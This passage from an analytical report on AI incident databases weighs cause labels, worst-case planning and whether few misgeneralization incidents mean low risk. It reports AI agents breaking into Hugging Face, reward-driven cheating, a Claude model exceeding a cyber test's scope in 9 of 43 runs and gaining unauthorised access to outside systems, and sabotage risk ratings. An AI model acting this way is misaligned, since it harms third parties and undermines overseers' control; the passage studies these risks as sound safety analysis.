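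The incidents involving children support the same approach. Coders labelled the fake nude images in Almendralejo malicious use, but *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* places the decisive control in what the app would generate. The coders labelled the false gun alert in the Baltimore area a reliability failure, but the school had the decisive control. In both cases, a funder who relied on the label could easily have approached the wrong people.

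Knowing the cause of an incident is still useful because it suggests how widely a remedy will work. Better monitoring might have stopped OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face. Correcting the rewards that encouraged cheating could also have reduced cheating in places that nobody monitors. Sorting by cause also favours harms that researchers can reproduce and measure. None of the tested defences would hinder a criminal who runs a video generator on his own computer, but fraud still needs attention.

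### Preparing for the worst plausible harm

Most of the total damage from AI may come from a few extreme events, as it does with earthquakes. If so, a funder who allocates money based on observed harm or the measured effect of controls could prevent many small losses but fail to prevent the largest one.

Google DeepMind's safety plan takes this view. It deals only with harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues argue that developers cannot wait to see such harm before deciding how to prevent it. They call this problem an "evidence dilemma" because developers must prepare before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make the harm possible.

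The plan puts misuse and misalignment ahead of mistakes because the first two involve an adversary, either a person or the AI system itself, that looks for gaps in the defences. Without an adversary, ordinary safety engineering can drastically reduce the risk. Shah, Irpan and colleagues point out that such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though partly because "severe" is such a high bar. They expect the same practices to work about as well on mistakes by AI.

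This order can be right even though most of the agent incidents had no attacker, because a lost database is far below the plan's threshold. The argument about mistakes is weaker in assuming that companies use the practices they know. Replit let development work share a database with a live site, and OpenAI let a suspicious evaluation continue after an alert. Most of the remedies for such mistakes already exist, so money would probably do more good spent on getting companies to adopt them than on research.

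Misgeneralization does not have a clear place in this order, because the plan's definitions make some of it misalignment and some of it mistakes.

Incident counts are very weak evidence about the chance of extreme events. The AIID has been open for six years, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale in that time. But even if the chance of one were 39 per cent every year, there would still be a 5 per cent probability of six years without one (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Hardly anyone believes the chance is that high, but ruling it out requires evidence other than incident counts.

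The same lack of evidence makes this position difficult to apply. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If its chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is $100 million a year, far more than the deletions cost in the worked example. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $1 million a year, less than the deletions cost. No database can show which figure is closer, and a funder who accepts any imaginable disaster as a reason to spend could justify any amount. Shah, Irpan and colleagues prioritize risks for which they can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise, and leave more speculative ones, such as novel risks from superintelligence, for later. This excludes some risks, but the funder still has to choose a probability for the rest.

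Incident databases may give useful warnings if smaller incidents come before serious ones. The plan assumes that general capabilities will not make large jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, smaller incidents may come first, and developers can test and correct their defences along the way. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities (a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways) might change suddenly with scale. After a sudden change, the first recorded incident could be very serious.

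*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as one of a series of increasingly worrying incidents. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided one as severe partly by luck, and he expects much worse unless the industry gives safety a higher priority. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but they show how one person can conclude from the same few records that the harm so far is small and another that it will soon be large.

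### Whether few misgeneralization incidents mean low risk

Misgeneralization seldom appears in the databases, and the closest label in the MIT tracker is almost never used. Funders can't infer from this that the risk is low, because the count would also be low if coders rarely recognised the cause, systems had few chances to do this kind of harm, nobody looked carefully, or the systems were not yet capable of doing much damage.

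A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how a high failure rate can produce few incident records. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. The nine runs also do not establish misgeneralization, since a faulty specification could produce the same behaviour. An editor would probably record all nine as a single incident, so readers of the database would not learn how often the behaviour occurred.

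The number of incidents found also depends on the search. Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, only after finding those transcripts in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The wider scan is fairly reassuring about the number of such cases, but one of the four went unnoticed for about seven months at the company that held the records, and a journalist would have had almost no chance of finding it.

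Limited capability is the most important explanation for anyone planning ahead. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

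Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review also does not estimate the risk from misgeneralization alone, because misalignment can come from a faulty specification too.

Its reasoning still undermines the inference that few incidents mean low risk. Suppose that a model misgeneralizes in one session in a thousand. If the worst it can do is lose files, the databases will contain a few cases of lost files. If a later model misgeneralizes just as often but can break into other companies' systems, it will do much more damage. In the formula, severity has risen while exposure and the harm rate have stayed the same, and no one could have predicted that rise from the earlier count.

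Estimates of these risks are already changing. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's 2026 report raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the separate danger that AI will automate AI research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

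A funder who spends little on misgeneralization because few incidents carry that label is therefore assuming that capabilities will stay limited. Tests like the one on Claude Mythos 5 are a better guide than incident counts because they measure how often a model exceeds its instructions when it has the means to do damage. Developers would need to repeat them for each new model.
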